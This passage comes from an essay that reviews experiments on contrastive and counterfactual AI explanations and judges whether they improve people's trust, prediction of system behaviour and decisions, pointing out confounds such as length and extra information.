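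The number of reasons the filter removes depends on the foil. If the question is why the agent got its card rather than going to the shop, Winikoff's rules seem to keep all six reasons, because the two plans have almost nothing in common. One of those reasons is Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people, using three scenarios with a robot that makes pancakes and three with a search-and-rescue drone. After exclusions, 104 people remained, split into three groups of about 35 that saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. The full and contrastive groups gave their explanations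 similar quality ratings in each of the six scenarios.

The wrong foil can make an explanation omit the reason a person wants. In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the foil is tossing it in the air. The filter removed the fact that the pancake was ready to be flipped, since that would have been true either way. But that fact was the only relevant reason for anyone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake now instead of waiting.

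Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. The medians were 3.5 and 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009), and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). But neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people given no explanation. In two scenarios, people given no explanation were also more confident that the system had done the right thing than people given a full one. Long explanations may have put people off, in which case any short explanation would have worked as well as a contrastive one. A fourth group, given two reasons chosen another way, could have tested this.

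The result for trust has two further problems. Winikoff removed 27 people because their answers to two sets of questions about trust didn't match, so the outcome being measured partly determined who stayed in the analysis. The systems were also trustworthy, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would also make people trust a faulty system more.

The longer explanation did better in Ahn and Alikhani's study, but in Winikoff's it was trusted less and rated equal in quality. Neither study isolates the effect of contrast. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) comes closer. Its 127 volunteers saw a simple AI system decide whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants got causal explanations, like "because he drank five units", and others got counterfactual ones, like "if he had drunk two units, he would have been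 under the limit". People were more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for AI decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) also found that people judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones.

These sentences are similar in length and mention the same feature, so the comparison is much fairer. But it tests counterfactual wording rather than contrast. A driver is either over the limit or under it, so both sentences have the same foil. The counterfactual sentence also adds the fact that two units would have been few enough to stay under the limit.

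People may prefer explanations that give an agent's purpose to counterfactual ones. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what a self-driving car did in 14 scenarios, and 382 others to rate the explanations. The raters scored explanations in terms of purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, and how purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of its rating. People wrote the explanations freely, so the two kinds could also have differed in length, detail or how well they fitted the scene.

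An explanation can give a purpose and a contrast at once. "It changed lanes to reach the exit" also explains why the car didn't stay in its lane. Gyevnar and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against counterfactual states than against contrast in general. A counterfactual state that shows a maze without ghosts, for example, leaves viewers to work out what the agent was trying to achieve.

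People who have to approve an agent's decisions seem to welcome contrastive explanations. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants supervised a ship's collision-avoidance system that explained its proposed manoeuvres. They generally found the contrastive explanations effective and satisfying, especially when these compared the proposal with other manoeuvres. Their answers also suggested a higher workload, although one participant thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. A supervisor who must accept or reject a manoeuvre has to think about the alternatives anyway, so the foil isn't extra information to process, as it might be for a spectator.

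Ratings provide mixed evidence that people prefer contrastive explanations. People rate counterfactual statements higher than equally short causal ones, but they often rate a fuller explanation or a statement of purpose even higher.

### Whether people predict the system better

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports an early experiment that counts against contrastive explanations. More than 200 people saw examples of a system at work with automatically generated explanations, then took a test of their understanding. People who learned why the system had behaved as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those who learned why it hadn't behaved in some other way understood it less well, though they still performed adequately. But the two kinds of explanation gave different information. An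 explanation of why something didn't happen has to describe missing conditions, which take readers more work to turn into a rule.

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted the system's decisions better than a control group that had seen only descriptions, but no better than people who had seen causal explanations. Celar and Byrne also found no advantage in prediction over causal explanations. In both experiments, people still rated the counterfactual explanations higher.

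Self-driving cars provide another null result. Winikoff reports that Omeiza and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between people who received contrastive explanations and people who received ordinary "why" explanations. The contrastive group was significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or a near miss. That makes sense, because blaming someone involves thinking about what they should have done instead. (Winikoff's own introduction cites the same study as evidence that contrastive explanations are "most effective", which is a generous reading.)

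The toy Pac-Man agent from earlier, which advances when twice its distance from the ghost plus its seconds of immunity exceeds 5, shows why one counterfactual may do little for prediction. Prediction tests use new states, and a single nearest change identifies only one point on the boundary between advancing and stopping. At (1, 4), the counterfactual state (0.5, 4) shows where the agent would stop if only the ghost moved. Someone who has seen this can predict the agent's behaviour at four seconds of immunity, but doesn't know how far away the ghost must be when only one second is left. With a second counterfactual, (1, 3), they could work out the whole boundary, provided they know it is a straight line.

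An explanation that gives more of the system's structure should therefore work better, and there is some evidence that it does. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, learned a causal model of how actions in StarCraft II affect the agent's goals. To explain why the agent didn't do something else, they compared the causal consequences of the two actions. In a study with 120 people, those who saw these explanations predicted the agent's actions more accurately, and were more satisfied, than those who saw two simpler kinds of explanation. This is one of the strongest results for a game-playing agent. But the explanations also described how an action served the agent's goals, so the benefit may have come from that rather than from the contrast.

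In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rule-based and example-based contrastive explanations of advice for people managing diabetes. Rules improved understanding slightly compared with no explanation. Participants saw no equally informative explanation without a contrast, so the result doesn't show that contrast caused the improvement.

There is reasonable evidence that people predict a system's behavior better with a counterfactual or contrastive explanation than with no explanation, but none of these experiments shows that contrast itself improves prediction.

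### Whether people decide better

The same explanation can help people predict an AI's decisions without helping them make good decisions themselves, or vice versa. Celar and Byrne ran four experiments with 731 people in total. In the second, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the system's, and this time counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones. One reason may be that the counterfactual sentence contains an extra fact. Someone deciding whether a person may drive needs to know how much alcohol is acceptable, and "if he had drunk two units" gives one acceptable amount.

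In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had people play a game over many rounds, choosing plants to feed a herd of aliens while a learned model determined how the herd grew. Some players received counterfactual explanations, which told them which choice would have led to a better result. These players did better than those who received no explanation, and also found the game's feedback more usable. The two groups differed in much more than contrast, because the explanations gave players better choices that the others had to find for themselves.

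A second experiment, in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), avoided that problem by comparing two kinds of counterfactual. One kind made the smallest change that would have led to the better result. The other was more plausible because it stayed closer to the model's training data. Players benefited less from the plausible ones, although they reported no difference in their experience of the game. Plausibility is still a concern for images, because the closest set of pixels is usually speckle, whereas a player can easily read the closest mixture of a few plants.

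People who get advice from an AI also need to know when to ignore it. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and identifying the type of forest on a piece of land. People knew more about the first task, and on that task, explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed met more of the researchers' criteria for helpfulness than the other kinds did. Counterfactual explanations didn't seem to help people trust the AI when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. The four kinds of explanation contained different information, so the study compared whole formats.

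In the diabetes experiment, neither rules nor examples improved people's performance. Both made people more likely to follow the advice, even when it was wrong. Winikoff cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues that found the opposite effect, with participants less likely to follow a system's recommendation when it came with an explanation. Whether following advice more or less often helps people depends on how good the advice is, so a study that measures only compliance can't show that explanations improve decisions.

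Some results are more positive. Ahn and Alikhani cite an experiment on recognising emotions in which contrastive explanations improved people's decisions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions*, by Buçinca and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that the choice of foil matters. Their system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained the difference between that choice and the AI's. The ordinary explanations, which they call "unilateral", only justified the AI's choice.

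In an experiment with 628 people, those who received contrastive explanations became better at making decisions on their own. While they had the AI's help, they were no less accurate than people who received unilateral explanations. A study that measured only assisted decisions would have missed this learning. The contrastive explanations also covered an option that the unilateral ones left out, so they contained more information as well as a foil. A useful control would contrast the AI's choice with an option the person was unlikely to have considered.

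Better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions. Some participants understood the Pac-Man agents but still chose the wrong one. The evidence that contrastive explanations improve decisions comes from a few experiments, in which the explanation usually also gave people a fact they could use.

### When a contrast is likely to help

The most consistent pattern is that the foil has to match the alternative the person has in mind. Ahn and Alikhani's participants liked counterfactual explanations best for refused loans, where the obvious foil is approval. Buçinca and colleagues' system predicted the foil from people's likely reasoning. Winikoff concludes from the pancake scenario that users should be able to name the foil themselves.

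When a question names no foil, Winikoff's software answers it for every possible foil and keeps any reason that appears in at least one answer. This makes the explanation longer but avoids leaving out the reason the person wanted. A similar approach for counterfactual states would show one image for each alternative action. An agent with five actions would need four images, which Huber and colleagues feared would be too many.

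Surprise is a plausible sign that someone wants a contrastive explanation, because a surprised person expected something else. The StarCraft study supports this only for the questions students asked. None of these experiments varied how surprising an action was and tested whether a contrastive explanation improved prediction or decisions. Penney and colleagues suggest that an explanation system could try to recognise unexpected behaviour and offer an explanation then. For agents with few possible actions, viewers could predict the next move, and a wrong prediction would both reveal the surprise and supply the foil.

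There is only weak evidence that contrast helps most in unfamiliar domains, even though people can't fill in the background themselves there. Celar and Byrne compared a familiar domain, drinking and driving, with chemical safety, which few people know much about. When the AI was right, people found explanations more helpful and made more accurate judgements in the familiar domain. When it was wrong, they did worse in the familiar domain. Prior knowledge seems to help when it matches the AI's output and get in the way when it doesn't, whatever form the explanation takes. Wang and Yin found that many explanations met none of their criteria on the task that people knew little about.

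The Alien Zoo is a partial exception, because counterfactual explanations helped players even though nobody knows beforehand what aliens eat. But players could test a suggestion in the next round and see whether the herd grew, which someone looking at a single explained decision cannot do.
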